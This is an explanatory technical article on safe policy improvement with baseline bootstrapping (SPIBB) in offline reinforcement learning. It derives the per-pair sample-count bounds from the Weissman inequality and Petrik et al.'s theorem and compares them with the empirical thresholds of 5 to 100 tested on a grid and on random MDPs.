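# How many samples safe policy improvement needs: count thresholds and sample bounds in baseline bootstrapping

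## Improving a policy from a fixed dataset

Safe policy improvement is a problem in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning about choosing sequences of actions to maximize reward. An operator has a working policy, or way of choosing actions, and a record of what happened while it ran. The operator wants a better policy but cannot run new experiments, and needs reasonable confidence before switching that the replacement will not be worse. Baseline bootstrapping, a method from 2019, keeps the old behavior wherever the record holds too few examples of an alternative. Theoretical and experimental estimates of how many examples are enough differ greatly.

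### States, actions and rewards

Researchers usually model such problems as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a patient's health condition as the state and the choice of medication as the action. Taking action a in state s leads to a next state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a) and earns a numerical reward. "Markov" refers to the assumption that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action.

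A policy, written π, gives the probability of choosing each action in each state. One run of a policy produces a series of rewards, and their sum, with later rewards counting for less, is the return of that run. The performance of the policy is its expected return from the initial state:

performance(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …]

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.95, a reward of 1 contributes about 0.60 if it arrives 10 steps from now and about 0.40 if it arrives 18 steps from now.

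*Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2019), which introduced the method, uses a five-by-five grid and this same discount factor. An agent starts in the bottom left corner and earns a reward of 1 only on reaching the top right corner. It can try to move up, down, left or right. The move goes in the chosen direction with probability 0.75, in the opposite direction with probability 0.05, and to each side with probability 0.10. The policy already in use, called the baseline policy (π_b), has a performance of 0.4, and the best possible policy has 0.6.

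### Why there may be only a dataset and a baseline

Many applications do not allow an algorithm to find a better policy by trial and error, as it could on a grid. Laroche and colleagues give the example of software that runs on many independent devices and that nobody can patch quickly. Their other examples are crop management and clinical tests, where several years may pass before anyone can assess the outcome of a treatment. A bad update there can stay in force for a long time, lose users' trust and do irreversible damage. A simulator does not always solve the problem. Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues (2023) observe in *More for Less* that there may be none, or that it may miss details that matter in the real application.

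A baseline usually exists because someone or something has already been doing the job. It may be a policy that engineers trained in a simulator and then deployed in the real environment, a dialogue system that experts designed by hand, or, in a hospital, whatever the clinicians do. *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea* recently presented a policy for giving loop diuretics (drugs that rid the body of excess fluid) learned from one hospital's past records. It estimated that the policy would have improved on the clinicians' decisions, but added that the result still needs prospective validation. The estimate is not enough on its own because it came from the same kind of historical record as the policy. Steier (2026), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, says that nobody should deploy a policy learned from hospital records without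 certifying, with quantified confidence, that it improves on the status quo.

### Counts and the estimated model

The dataset is a list of transitions, each recording a state, the action taken there, the reward and the next state. In safe policy improvement the baseline normally collected these data. The count of a state-action pair, N(s, a), is the number of times the pair appears in the list. Dividing counts gives an estimate of each transition probability:

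P̂(s′ | s, a) = N(s, a, s′) / N(s, a)

where N(s, a, s′) is the number of times that action a in state s led to s′.

Suppose the agent on the grid has chosen "up" eight times in a cell near the middle, and it went up five times, left twice, right once and never down. The estimated probabilities are 0.625 for up, 0.25 for left, 0.125 for right and 0 for down, while the true values are 0.75, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.05. These estimates roughly match the true values, although they wrongly imply that the agent can't slip down. With two samples, each estimate can only be 0, 0.5 or 1.

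The estimated model is the MDP whose transition probabilities are these frequencies. Researchers often call it the maximum likelihood (MLE) model. An obvious way to use a dataset is to build this model and compute the policy that performs best in it, as though it were the real environment. Laroche and colleagues call this approach Basic RL.

### How an action tried twice can look best

Suppose a clinic chooses one treatment for each patient. Its standard treatment works for 60% of patients, and ten other treatments each work for only 30%, but nobody at the clinic knows these figures. The baseline policy gives the standard treatment to 80% of patients and each of the others to 2%, so its success rate is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 54%.

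After 100 patients, the clinic has used the standard treatment 80 times, with 48 successes, and each of the ten other treatments twice. The estimated success rate of the standard treatment is 48/80 = 0.60, which is also its true rate. Each of the other treatments works 30% of the time, so it succeeds twice in a row with probability 0.3² = 0.09. The probability that at least one of the ten has a perfect record is 1 − 0.91¹⁰, or about 61%. When that happens, the estimated model gives that treatment a 100% success rate, the optimal policy in the model uses it for every patient, and the true success rate drops from 54% to 30%. In the other 39% of cases, the algorithm chooses the standard treatment and the success rate rises to 60%. The average over possible datasets is about 42%, well below the original 54%.

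*The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare, 2020) gives a more extreme version. One action succeeds with probability 0.99 and appears 10,000 times in the data, while each of 999 others succeeds with probability 0.01 and appears once. Almost certainly, at least one bad action succeeded on its only try and the good action failed at least once. Choosing the action with the highest average therefore almost never selects the good one.

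Buckman and colleagues also prove a general bound that explains the pattern. The loss from picking the candidate with the highest estimated value depends on two terms. The first is small as long as at least one good candidate's value is not underestimated by much. The second is the largest overestimate among all the candidates, so a single bad candidate with a lucky record is enough to make it large. This effect is usually called the optimizer's curse.

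Buckman and colleagues defend the example of a thousand actions by pointing out that in a problem with many states, the candidates are whole policies, and their number grows exponentially with the number of states. With four actions in each of 24 cells besides the goal, even the small grid has 4²⁴, or about 280 trillion, policies that pick one fixed action per cell.

A larger dataset also doesn't help if the extra samples cover the wrong state-action pairs, so the total sample count can be very misleading; the count for each pair is what matters. Chen and colleagues consider two actions with noisy rewards that average 1 and 0. The dataset contains the worse action exactly once, and all remaining samples are of the better one. Picking the action with the higher observed average then loses at least 0.075 in expectation, however large the dataset grows.

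The grid experiments show the same thing in a problem with many steps. Laroche and colleagues generated a dataset with the baseline, trained a policy on it, measured that policy's true performance, and repeated the procedure 100,000 times. Basic RL beat the baseline on average but fairly often produced catastrophic policies, sometimes even from very large datasets. They attribute this to the baseline taking some actions so rarely that even a large dataset contains certain state-action pairs only once or twice, which leads the optimization to exploit chance results in those few samples. A second experiment supports this explanation. When a uniformly random policy collected the data, so that no action was rare, Basic RL became safe with 100 trajectories (complete runs from start to goal).

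An average hides such failures, so papers in this field also report the conditional value at risk, or CVaR. The 1%-CVaR is the mean performance over the worst 1% of repeated runs, or 1,000 of the 100,000 runs in the grid experiment. For the clinic above, the 10%-CVaR would be 30%, since far more than a tenth of all datasets lead to a bad treatment. Computing the CVaR requires many datasets and knowledge of the true environment, so it is useful for testing algorithms in simulation, but an operator with a single dataset cannot use it to check a particular policy.

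### The guarantee

What the operator can ask for is a guarantee about the algorithm. Safe policy improvement requires that

Pr[ performance(new) ≥ performance(baseline) − ζ ] ≥ 1 − δ

with both performances measured in the true environment. The same inequality is the target in Wienhöft and colleagues' work and in Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, which makes it possible to compare how much data different methods need.

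The failure probability δ is the risk that the guarantee does not hold. One way to read it is to imagine collecting the dataset afresh many times and running the algorithm on each one. The new policy may fall more than ζ below the baseline in at most a fraction δ of cases. Laroche and colleagues start from a slightly different reading, in which the data are given and the environment is uncertain. At the clinic, choosing the best-looking treatment falls 24 percentage points below the baseline in 61% of datasets. With an allowed loss of ζ = 0.1, this method meets the requirement only if the operator accepts a δ of at least 0.61. Setting δ = 0.1 does not limit the size of the loss in the remaining 10% of cases.

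The allowed loss ζ is how far the new policy may fall below the baseline without breaking the guarantee. Galesloot and colleagues stress that, despite its name, "safe policy improvement" does not assure improvement when ζ is positive. They add that the guarantee is only relative to the baseline, so if the baseline is dangerous, a policy nearly as good may be too. The earlier *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) instead lets the user specify an absolute performance floor, together with δ.

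Returning the baseline unchanged satisfies the inequality with ζ = 0 and δ = 0, so the difficulty is in satisfying it with a different policy. Thomas and colleagues show why an ordinary statistical test is not enough. If an algorithm tests two candidate policies on the same data, each with error probability δ, the chance of wrongly accepting one of them can reach 2δ, and a real search considers far more than two. They therefore use a fifth of the data to find one candidate and test it on the rest. The work on baseline bootstrapping instead bounds the error of the estimated model, so that the guarantee covers whichever policy the search returns.

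Turning errors in probabilities into errors in performance requires a known upper bound, V_max, on the absolute value of the return. If no reward exceeds R_max in absolute value, R_max/(1 − γ) is always a valid bound. For R_max = 1 and γ = 0.95, it equals 20. Knowledge of the problem can give a much smaller bound. On the grid, the agent collects a reward of 1 only once, so V_max = 1. An allowed loss of 0.1 is modest on that scale but would be tiny in a problem where returns reached 20.

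A guarantee is empty when ζ is at least as large as any loss that could occur. Returns lie between −V_max and V_max, so an allowed loss of 2V_max or more excludes nothing, and often a much smaller ζ is already empty. On the grid, the baseline scores 0.4 and no policy can score below 0, so a guarantee with ζ = 0.4 would hold for every policy. Even ζ = 0.2 would give a weak guarantee, because it allows a loss as large as the most any policy could gain over the baseline. Laroche and colleagues note that the theorem they built on would have given a trivial bound in all their experiments, because its error term would have taken its largest possible value.

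All of this assumes that the MDP describes the application correctly and that the future resembles the past. Thomas and colleagues warn that otherwise the probabilities are only approximate. This is a strong assumption in medicine. *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning*, another study based on past hospital records, acknowledges that intensive-care data are unlikely to satisfy the Markov property fully.

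Within the model, though, more samples of the rare actions do fix the problem. Suppose the clinic had tried each of its ten weaker treatments more often, with the estimate for the standard treatment still at 60%:

| Times each weaker treatment was tried | Successes it needs to look better than the standard | Chance that at least one of the ten does |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 61% |
| 5 | 4 | 27% |
| 10 | 7 | 10% |
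| 20 | 13 | 1.3% |

Twenty samples would be enough for most purposes, but this calculation uses the true success rates, which the clinic does not know. It also covers only a single decision, and in most problems errors at one step carry over into the next. An operator with one dataset needs a rule for how many samples of an action justify departing from the baseline, and the rule must work without knowing the true success rates.

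## Why the first guarantees grew with the number of states, 2003 to 2016

Before baseline bootstrapping, one way to ensure safe improvement was to collect enough data to make the whole estimated model accurate. If every transition probability is nearly right, the best policy in the model should be nearly the best in reality, so it can't fall far below the baseline. In a 2003 Hewlett-Packard Labs technical report, Tsachy Weissman and four co-authors bounded how far observed frequencies can lie from the true probabilities. *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* (Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh, 2016) bounded the performance loss from using a model with errors of a given size. Laroche and colleagues later combined these results into a minimum count for every state-action pair, which grows roughly in proportion to the number of states.

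### How far frequencies stray from probabilities

The L1 error of a state-action pair is the sum of the absolute differences between the true and estimated probabilities of each possible next state. It never exceeds 2. In the earlier example of eight attempts to go up on the grid, the estimates were 0.625, 0.25, 0.125 and 0, and the true values were 0.75, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.05. The differences are 0.125, 0.15, 0.025 and 0.05, so the L1 error is 0.35.

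Doubling the total error on the successors whose frequency is too high, here left and right, gives the same number. Their combined frequency is 0.375 and their combined probability is 0.20, a gap of 0.175, which is half of 0.35. This always works because the overestimates and underestimates must cancel. Berend and Kontorovich (2012), in *On the Convergence of the Empirical Distribution*, give the general identity: the L1 error is twice the largest error in the probability of any set of successors.

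To keep the L1 error below ε, it is therefore enough that no set of successors has a frequency ε/2 or more above its probability. For one fixed set, this is like estimating the bias of a coin, since each sample either lands in the set or doesn't. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent samples, the frequency after N samples is too high by ε/2 or more with probability at most exp(−2N(ε/2)²), which equals exp(−Nε²/2). With k possible successors there are 2^k sets. The estimates for the empty set and the full set can't be wrong, which leaves 2^k − 2. Adding up the failure probabilities of all these sets gives

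Pr[L1 error ≥ ε] ≤ (2^k − 2) · exp(−Nε²/2)

Work on safe policy improvement uses this form of the Weissman inequality. Mardia, Jiao and colleagues (2018), in *Concentration Inequalities for the Empirical Distribution of Discrete Distributions*, restate the original, which has a better exponent when the true distribution is lopsided. For an action that leads to the same state 99% of the time, that exponent would cut the number of samples needed by more than half. But an operator who doesn't know the true probabilities has to assume the worst case, in which some set of successors has probability one half.

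The number of samples needed grows only linearly with k, because solving for N replaces the factor 2^k with its logarithm, about 0.69k. For 25 successors, this turns a factor of over 33 million into a term of about 17. A more obvious argument bounds the error of each successor's probability separately and requires each to be accurate to ε/k. Berend and Kontorovich mention the resulting estimate as a rough one, and under it N grows faster than k². With 25 successors, an L1 error of 0.22 and a failure probability of 0.001, this argument requires about 70,000 samples, while the Weissman inequality requires about 1,000.

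### Covering all pairs at once

An MDP has one such distribution for every state-action pair. With |S| states and |A| actions, that makes |S||A| distributions, and the estimates for all of them have to be good at the same time. The probability that at least one of several bad events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, whether or not the events are independent. Petrik and colleagues therefore allow each pair a failure probability of δ/(|S||A|). They set k = |S|, because in general an action might lead to any state, and ignore the −2. Solving for ε gives an error bound for each pair:

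ε(s, a) = √( (2 / N(s, a)) · log(|S||A|2^|S| / δ) )

With probability at least 1 − δ, every pair's L1 error is within its own bound. (The logarithm is the natural one.)

A problem the size of the grid has 25 states and 4 actions, and so 100 pairs. With δ = 0.1, each pair may fail with probability 0.001. If the dataset contains 1,000 samples of every pair, the logarithm is log(100 × 2²⁵ / 0.1), or about 24.2, and the bound is √(2 × 24.2 / 1,000), or about 0.22. The probability that a given set of successors has a frequency 0.11 too high, half the bound, is at most about 3 in 100 billion. Each of the 100 pairs has about 33.6 million such sets, so these probabilities add up to about 0.1, which matches δ.

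Of the 24.2, the 2²⁵ sets contribute 17.3, the 100 pairs 4.6 and 1/δ 2.3. Dividing δ among the pairs therefore adds fairly little, and ten times as many pairs, with the same number of successors, would add only 2.3 more.

The error bound of 0.22 after 1,000 samples is not far from the actual error when an action leads to 25 states with equal probability. Berend and Kontorovich prove inequalities that put the average L1 error in that case between about 0.11 and 0.16, while the bound has to cover the worst of 100 pairs.

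A tighter inequality wouldn't help much either. Any method needs a number of samples at least proportional to k/ε² to learn an arbitrary distribution over k outcomes to within an L1 error of ε. Berend and Kontorovich have a bound that avoids the factor 2^k, but in this example it comes to 0.28, which is worse. Mardia and colleagues improve on the Weissman inequality when k is close to N or larger, but in that range their bound on the L1 error is still above 1, far too large for a useful performance guarantee.

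Petrik and colleagues assume N(s, a) independent samples for each state-action pair. In a dataset of trajectories, the counts depend on where earlier actions led, and a fully rigorous proof has to account for that.

### From errors in the model to errors in performance

Now take a single policy and evaluate it in two models that have the same rewards but whose transition probabilities differ by an L1 error of at most ε for every pair. Consider one step. In each model, the expected value of the next state is an average of state values weighted by the transition probabilities. Changing the weights by a total of ε changes this average by at most εV_max, because no state's value exceeds V_max in absolute terms. The same error can recur at every later step, discounted by another factor of γ each time, so the two estimates of the policy's performance differ by at most

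γεV_max + γ²εV_max + γ³εV_max + … = γεV_max / (1 − γ)

At γ = 0.95, the factor γ/(1 − γ) is 19. With ε = 0.22 and V_max = 1, as on the grid, the possible error in performance is 4.2. Since every policy on the grid has a performance between 0 and 1, a thousand samples of every pair yield no guarantee.

Much of the slack is in the bound for a single step, which allows for every successor with too high a frequency being worth V_max and every successor with too low a frequency being worth −V_max. Real values are rarely this extreme. Suppose that the cells above and to the right of the agent, which are nearer the goal, are worth 0.6 and the cells below and to the left are worth 0.5. With the eight samples from before, the estimated value of the next state is 0.575 and the true value is 0.585. The actual error is therefore 0.01, but the L1 bound allows an error of 0.35. Later proofs reduce this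 slack by bounding the error in the values directly.

Theorem 8 of Petrik and colleagues applies the bound to the policy that is optimal in the estimated model, which is the policy that Basic RL computes. Write Δ for the largest possible difference between any policy's performance in the model and in reality. The proof has three steps:

- The chosen policy's true performance is at most Δ below its estimated performance.
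- Its estimated performance is at least as high as that of the truly best policy, because the chosen policy is optimal in the model.
- The estimated performance of the truly best policy is at most Δ below its true performance.

So the chosen policy loses at most 2Δ compared with the best possible one. Petrik and colleagues use R_max/(1 − γ) for V_max, which gives

loss ≤ 2γR_max / (1 − γ)² · max ε(s, a)

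where the maximum is over all state-action pairs. The number of policies that the search considers does not appear, so even with the 280 trillion on the grid, the optimizer's curse can cost no more than 2Δ.

The baseline doesn't appear either. Theorem 8 compares the new policy with the best possible policy, and safety follows only because the baseline can't be better than the best. On the grid, the baseline scores 0.4 and the best policy 0.6, so data that satisfied the theorem with ζ = 0.1 would guarantee a score of at least 0.5. That is an improvement of at least 0.1 over the baseline, though the operator had asked only for a score of at least 0.3.

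### The assembled requirement

What remains is algebra. Require the loss to be at most ζ, write V_max for R_max/(1 − γ), drop the remaining factor γ (it is below 1), insert the formula for ε and solve for the count. Laroche and colleagues state the result as a condition on every state-action pair:

N(s, a) ≥ 8V_max² / (ζ²(1 − γ)²) · log(2|S||A|2^|S| / δ)

Laroche and colleagues' formula has a 2 in front of |S||A| that Petrik and colleagues' does not. The 2 probably comes from the rewards, which Laroche and colleagues estimate from the data along with the transitions, while Petrik and colleagues assume they are known. The difference is small because the 2 adds only 0.7 to the logarithm.

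Each part of the requirement has its own origin. The right-hand column gives the values for the grid with ζ = 0.1 and δ = 0.1:

| Part | Where it comes from | On the grid |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | The 2 in the Weissman bound on ε, times the square of the 2 in Theorem 8 | 8 |
| 1/ζ² | Errors in frequencies shrink only with the square root of N | 100 |
| V_max²/(1 − γ)² | An error of up to εV_max can recur over a horizon of about 1/(1 − γ) steps | 400 |
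| log 2^\|S\| | The sets of successors for one pair | 17.3 |
| log(\|S\|\|A\|) | The division of δ among all pairs | 4.6 |
| log(2/δ) | The failure probability and the extra 2 | 3.0 |

The top three numbers multiply to 320,000 and the bottom three add up to 24.9. The product of these two results is about 8 million, so the guarantee requires about 8 million samples of each of the 100 state-action pairs in the five-by-five grid, or at least 800 million transitions in total.

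Halving ζ would quadruple the required number of samples. Raising V_max from 1 to the generic bound R_max/(1 − γ), which is 20 here, would multiply the requirement by 400, to over 3 billion samples per pair. The requirement would then grow with the fourth power of the horizon.

On a problem this small, the number of states affects the requirement much less than the horizon and the allowed loss do, but that changes as problems grow. With 10,000 states and four actions, dividing δ among the pairs adds only 10.6 to the logarithm, while the sets of successors add 6,931. The requirement per pair is then almost exactly proportional to the number of states. Since there are also more pairs to sample, the total dataset grows roughly with the square of the number of states.

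### Why one rare action spoils the guarantee

Theorem 8 depends on the largest error over all pairs. If 99 pairs on the grid have 8 million samples each and the last has two, the bound on the loss is no better than if every pair had two. With so few samples, the formula for ε gives a number above 2, which is the largest possible L1 error, so it doesn't limit the error at all. On the grid, this happens for any pair with 12 samples or fewer.

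Taking the maximum is crude, but the optimizer's curse means the search may well pick a policy that uses a badly sampled action, perhaps repeatedly. The theorem doesn't limit how often the policy can do this, so the proof has to cover the worst case.

This condition is hard to meet with data that a baseline collected. If the rarest pair makes up one in 10,000 transitions, collecting 8 million samples of it takes about 80 billion transitions. If the baseline never takes some action, no dataset it collects is large enough. Petrik and colleagues assume a deterministic baseline, which takes only one action in each state, so data from that baseline alone could never meet the condition. In their grid experiment, a uniformly random policy gathered the samples, so no action was rare.

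"Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret" proves Theorem 8 for the most straightforward method, which the paper argues against, and points out that the resulting policy may not be safe. It does not offer the theorem as a rule for how much data to collect. It proposes instead to consider every model within the error bounds and choose the policy whose smallest gain over the baseline across those models is largest. Keeping the baseline gives a gain of exactly zero in every model, so the chosen policy can do no worse than the baseline if the true environment is among the models considered, which it is with probability at least 1 − δ.

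Their bound for this method replaces the maximum error with average errors, weighted by how often the true optimal policy and the baseline visit each state. Leaving an action unsampled therefore doesn't weaken the bound if neither policy uses it. However, they also prove that finding the policy this method requires is NP-hard, so there is probably no efficient algorithm for it.

Another test takes less computation but can be far too strict. It accepts a new policy only if its worst-case return is higher than the baseline's best-case return. In one of Petrik and colleagues' examples, the new policy earns exactly 1 more than the baseline whichever way an uncertain state turns out, returning −9 when the baseline returns −10, and 11 when the baseline returns 10. The test rejects the new policy because its worst case, −9, is below the baseline's best case, 10.

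Petrik and colleagues also give an approximate algorithm, which assumes that the transitions of the baseline's own actions have no error. Laroche and colleagues object that if the baseline takes every action at least occasionally, as it does in all their experiments, the algorithm amounts to Basic RL. Baseline bootstrapping avoids the problem by exempting rare pairs from the requirement and copying the baseline on those pairs.

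### What fewer successors would save

The exponent in log 2^|S| is |S| because the proof allows every action to lead to every state, which is true of few environments. On the grid, a move can end in at most four cells. A reliable upper limit on the number of successors can replace |S|. The operator doesn't need to know which states those are, because a successor with probability zero never appears in the data and so adds nothing to the L1 error.

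Using k = 4 in the worked example, with 1,000 samples of every pair, lowers the L1 bound from 0.22 to 0.14. In the assembled requirement, the logarithm falls from 24.9 to 10.4 and the count from 8 million to about 3.3 million samples per pair. The saving is larger in the randomly generated MDPs on which Laroche and colleagues also tested their method, which have 50 states, with each action leading to only four of them. At δ = 0.1, the logarithm drops from 43 to 11, so about a quarter of the samples would be enough. With 10,000 states and four successors per action, the requirement would be over 400 times smaller, because with the number of successors fixed, it grows only with the logarithm of the number of states.

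Sometimes an operator knows much more than the number of successors. In another experiment, Petrik and colleagues computed policies for buying and selling electricity with a battery. The state combines the battery's charge, its remaining capacity and the current price. Engineers understand how batteries charge and wear out, so only the price movements are uncertain. This leaves 10 distributions over 10 price levels to estimate from data, whereas a method without this knowledge would have to estimate transitions for 1,000 state-action pairs. The operator's actions also don't affect how prices move, so rare actions are not a problem, although high prices are still rarer than low ones.

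Even this does not make Theorem 8 useful when the horizon is long. The discount factor in the battery problem is 0.9999, so the L1 error would have to be below about 0.0001 for the theorem to rule out even the largest possible loss. By the Weissman inequality, at δ = 0.1, that takes more than 2 billion samples at each price level.

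## The count becomes a setting, 2017 to 2022

Theorem 8 requires enough samples of every state-action pair, so a single rare action can make it useless. Laroche and colleagues, who first circulated their method as a preprint in late 2017, turned this theorem's minimum count into a setting of the algorithm, N∧, which the user chooses. If a pair's count reaches N∧, the new policy may change how often it takes that action in that state. Otherwise the pair is "bootstrapped", and the new policy must take the action exactly as often as the baseline does.

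### One update with four actions

SPIBB computes its policy by alternating two steps. The first estimates the value of each action in each state, which is the expected return in the estimated model from taking that action and then following the current policy. The second uses these values to update the policy. In each state, it copies the baseline's probabilities for the bootstrapped actions and gives the remaining probability to the highest-valued of the other actions, called free actions, whereas basic RL would give all the probability to the highest-valued action overall.

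An appendix to Laroche and colleagues' paper works through one state with four actions, of which the first and the last are rare in the data. The last column, for comparison, is what Basic RL would do:

| Action | Estimated value | Status | Baseline | SPIBB | Π≤b-SPIBB | Basic RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | bootstrapped | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | free | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | free | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0 |
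| 4 | 4 | bootstrapped | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 |

Action 4 has the highest estimated value but too few samples, so its probability stays at 0.2. Action 1 has the lowest estimate, also from too few samples, and keeps its probability of 0.1 because a low estimate from a few samples is no more reliable than a high one. The baseline gave actions 2 and 3 a combined probability of 0.7, and all of it goes to action 3. The average estimated value in this state rises from 2.6 to 3.0. Basic RL would raise it to 4.0 by always choosing action 4, despite its few samples.

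The variant Π≤b-SPIBB can lower the probability of a bootstrapped action but not raise it. Here it drops action 1 and reaches 3.2. Laroche and colleagues have no safety proof for it, although it did better than the original in most of their experiments.

Each update changes what happens later in a run and therefore the values of earlier states, so the algorithm repeats both steps until the policy stops changing. Laroche and colleagues prove that the final policy performs best in the estimated model among all policies that obey the copying rule. The algorithm takes hardly any longer to run than Basic RL.

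SPIBB can alter the policy in a state only if at least two actions there have N∧ samples each. If only one action is free, it gets back exactly the probability it already had, and the policy in that state stays the same. SPIBB can therefore never change a deterministic baseline.

### The clinic again

In the clinic example, the standard treatment has 80 patients and each of the ten weaker ones has two. With N∧ = 2, every treatment is free and SPIBB does the same as Basic RL, whose success rate averages about 42%. With any higher threshold, at most the standard treatment is free, so SPIBB returns the baseline, whose success rate is 54%.

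The clinic can then only wait for more data. If each weaker treatment goes to exactly 2% of patients, all ten reach a count of 5 after 250 patients, 10 after 500 and 20 after 1,000. By the earlier calculation, the chance that at least one of them then looks better than the standard is 27% at a count of 5, 10% at 10 and 1.3% at 20. If none does, the success rate rises to 60%. A bad switch is therefore much less likely with a threshold of 20 than with a threshold of 5, but the clinic has to treat four times as many patients before it can improve.

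The variant does well here with only the first 100 patients. It drops every rare treatment that failed at least once and keeps 2% of patients on each one that never failed. On average, about one of the ten rare treatments never failed, so the success rate is about 59.5%. Even if none of the ten had failed, the variant would still match the baseline's 54%. It does well because the treatments the clinic rarely uses are worse. If one of them were excellent, two failures could be enough for the variant to drop it, which is why a general guarantee is hard to prove.

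### Theorem 2

The guarantee for SPIBB is Theorem 2 of Laroche and colleagues. With probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy's performance is at most ζ below the baseline's, where

ζ = (4V_max / (1 − γ)) · √( (2 / N∧) · log(2|S||A|2^|S| / δ) ) − estimated gain

The square root is the Weissman inequality's bound on the L1 error for N∧ samples. The estimated gain is the new policy's performance minus the baseline's, both in the estimated model. It can't be negative, because the baseline also obeys the copying rule and SPIBB picks the best policy that does. Once the algorithm has run, the user can compute ζ from the gain. If the gain is larger than the first term, ζ is negative and the theorem guarantees a real improvement.

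On the five-by-five grid, with V_max = 1, γ = 0.95 and δ = 0.1, the formula reduces to

ζ = 565 / √N∧ − estimated gain

Raising N∧ shrinks the first term slowly, since halving it requires quadrupling the threshold. It also puts more pairs below the threshold, which leaves fewer policies to choose from, so the estimated gain stays the same or falls. Laroche and colleagues describe the aim as a threshold "large enough to ensure safety and small enough to ensure improvement".

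At N∧ = 0, no pair is bootstrapped and SPIBB is Basic RL. The estimated gain is as large as it can be, but the formula's first term is infinite. When N∧ exceeds every count in the dataset, SPIBB returns the baseline, so the gain and the true loss are both zero. The formula still gives a positive ζ because its first term doesn't depend on how far the new policy departs from the baseline.

Theorem 2 is weaker than Theorem 8 in one respect, because it compares the new policy only with the baseline and not with the best possible policy. Unlike Theorem 8, it applies to datasets in which some pairs never appear.

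### Why the number of states stays in the bound

In their proof, Laroche and colleagues treat each rare action as part of whatever free action came before it, so they never estimate rare actions on their own. Without this step, it isn't obvious that copying the baseline on rare pairs would help, because the new policy still takes those actions occasionally, and the estimated model may be badly wrong about where they lead.

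The proof does this with options, a standard device in reinforcement learning that packages several steps into one long action. Each option starts with a free action. At the next state, it either ends, which lets the policy make a new free choice, or continues with a bootstrapped action, as the baseline sometimes would. In the state with four actions above, the baseline gives probability 0.7 to free actions and 0.3 to bootstrapped ones, so an option that arrives there ends with probability 0.7. Otherwise it continues, taking action 4 twice as often as action 1, and the same rule applies in the next state.

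Every policy that obeys the copying rule has the same probabilities, 0.7 and 0.3, in this state. All these policies therefore use the same options and differ only in which one they start where a choice is allowed. The problem becomes a new decision process whose actions are the options. No option is rare, because each begins with a pair that has at least N∧ samples.

The data also contain samples of the options. After each free pair in the record, the baseline kept acting, so following the run to the next free action shows where the option ended. This works only if the baseline collected the data, because another policy would have taken the rare actions in the wrong proportions.

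From there, the proof resembles the one for Theorem 8:

- With at least N∧ samples of each option, the Weissman inequality bounds the L1 error of the (discounted) distribution over the states where it ends.
- For any policy that obeys the copying rule, performance in the estimated model and in reality then differ by at most 2V_max/(1 − γ) times this error bound.
- Both the new policy and the baseline obey the rule. Comparing them uses the second step twice, which gives the 4 in the theorem, and the difference between their estimated performances remains as the estimated gain.

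The factor of 2 in the second step is new. In Theorem 8, one step can earn at most R_max, but an option may collect rewards over many steps, and their total could be close to V_max. Laroche and colleagues suspect that a sharper argument would remove the factor, but they haven't proved it. Removing it would cut the required number of samples to a quarter, since that number depends on the factor's square.

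The options also explain why the formula contains |S| even for environments where each action has few successors. One move on the grid can end in at most four cells. An option that starts in the central cell and lasts up to three moves can end in any of 21 of the 25 cells, and a longer one can end anywhere. The proof therefore has to count every state as a possible end point, rather than only four.

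This is pessimistic about most options because the Weissman inequality doesn't account for how unlikely the distant cells are. If every cell had a 0.3 probability of a bootstrapped action, only 2.7% of options would last more than three moves.

### Thresholds from 5 to 100 on the grid

Laroche and colleagues didn't use the theorem to set N∧ in their experiments. On the grid, they tried nine thresholds (5, 7, 10, 15, 20, 30, 50, 70 and 100) with datasets of between 10 and 10,000 trajectories. As before, they ran each combination 100,000 times and regarded a setting as safe if its 1%-CVaR was no lower than the baseline's 0.4.

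By this standard, SPIBB was safe except with low thresholds on the smallest datasets (10 trajectories), where it fell slightly short. Higher thresholds made the algorithm more cautious. With N∧ = 20, SPIBB was safe and still came close to the optimal 0.6 on large datasets. The variant Π≤b-SPIBB stayed above the baseline even with N∧ = 5.

The second set of experiments used the randomly generated MDPs, which have 50 states according to the paper's main text but 25 according to its appendix. Laroche and colleagues also varied the quality of the baseline, from a tenth to nine-tenths of the way between a uniformly random policy and the optimal one.

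The quality of the baseline mattered a lot. With the worst baseline, Basic RL was safe and beat SPIBB on average, while SPIBB with N∧ = 10 was too cautious on small datasets, since there is little reason to copy an almost random policy. With the best baseline, Laroche and colleagues judged only the two SPIBB algorithms safe. The variant was slightly unsafe at the lowest thresholds but became fully safe as N∧ rose, and it still found some improvements.

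"Safe" has a looser meaning in this last case. Laroche and colleagues still count performance as good if the loss is half the distance between the baseline and the optimal policy. When the baseline is nine-tenths of the way from random to optimal, that loss is a twentieth of the distance from random to optimal. The optimal policy scores about 0.6 on average, so the loss is at most about 0.03. They add that Theorem 2 predicts such a loss, but the theorem only allows for it. With 50 states and N∧ = 10, its first term is about 234, too large to exclude any loss.

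### When another policy collects the data

SPIBB's proof requires data collected by the baseline, but Laroche and colleagues also tested it in the grid experiment on randomly collected data, where it copied the usual baseline on rare state-action pairs. It still outperformed the competing methods, but it was not completely safe when N∧ was 10 or less and the dataset had 20 trajectories or fewer.

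One likely reason is that a random policy spreads its samples evenly. Many pairs then pass a low threshold with barely enough samples, and each adds to the risk of the optimizer's curse. When the baseline collects the data, its preferred actions have counts far above the threshold, while most alternatives stay below it.

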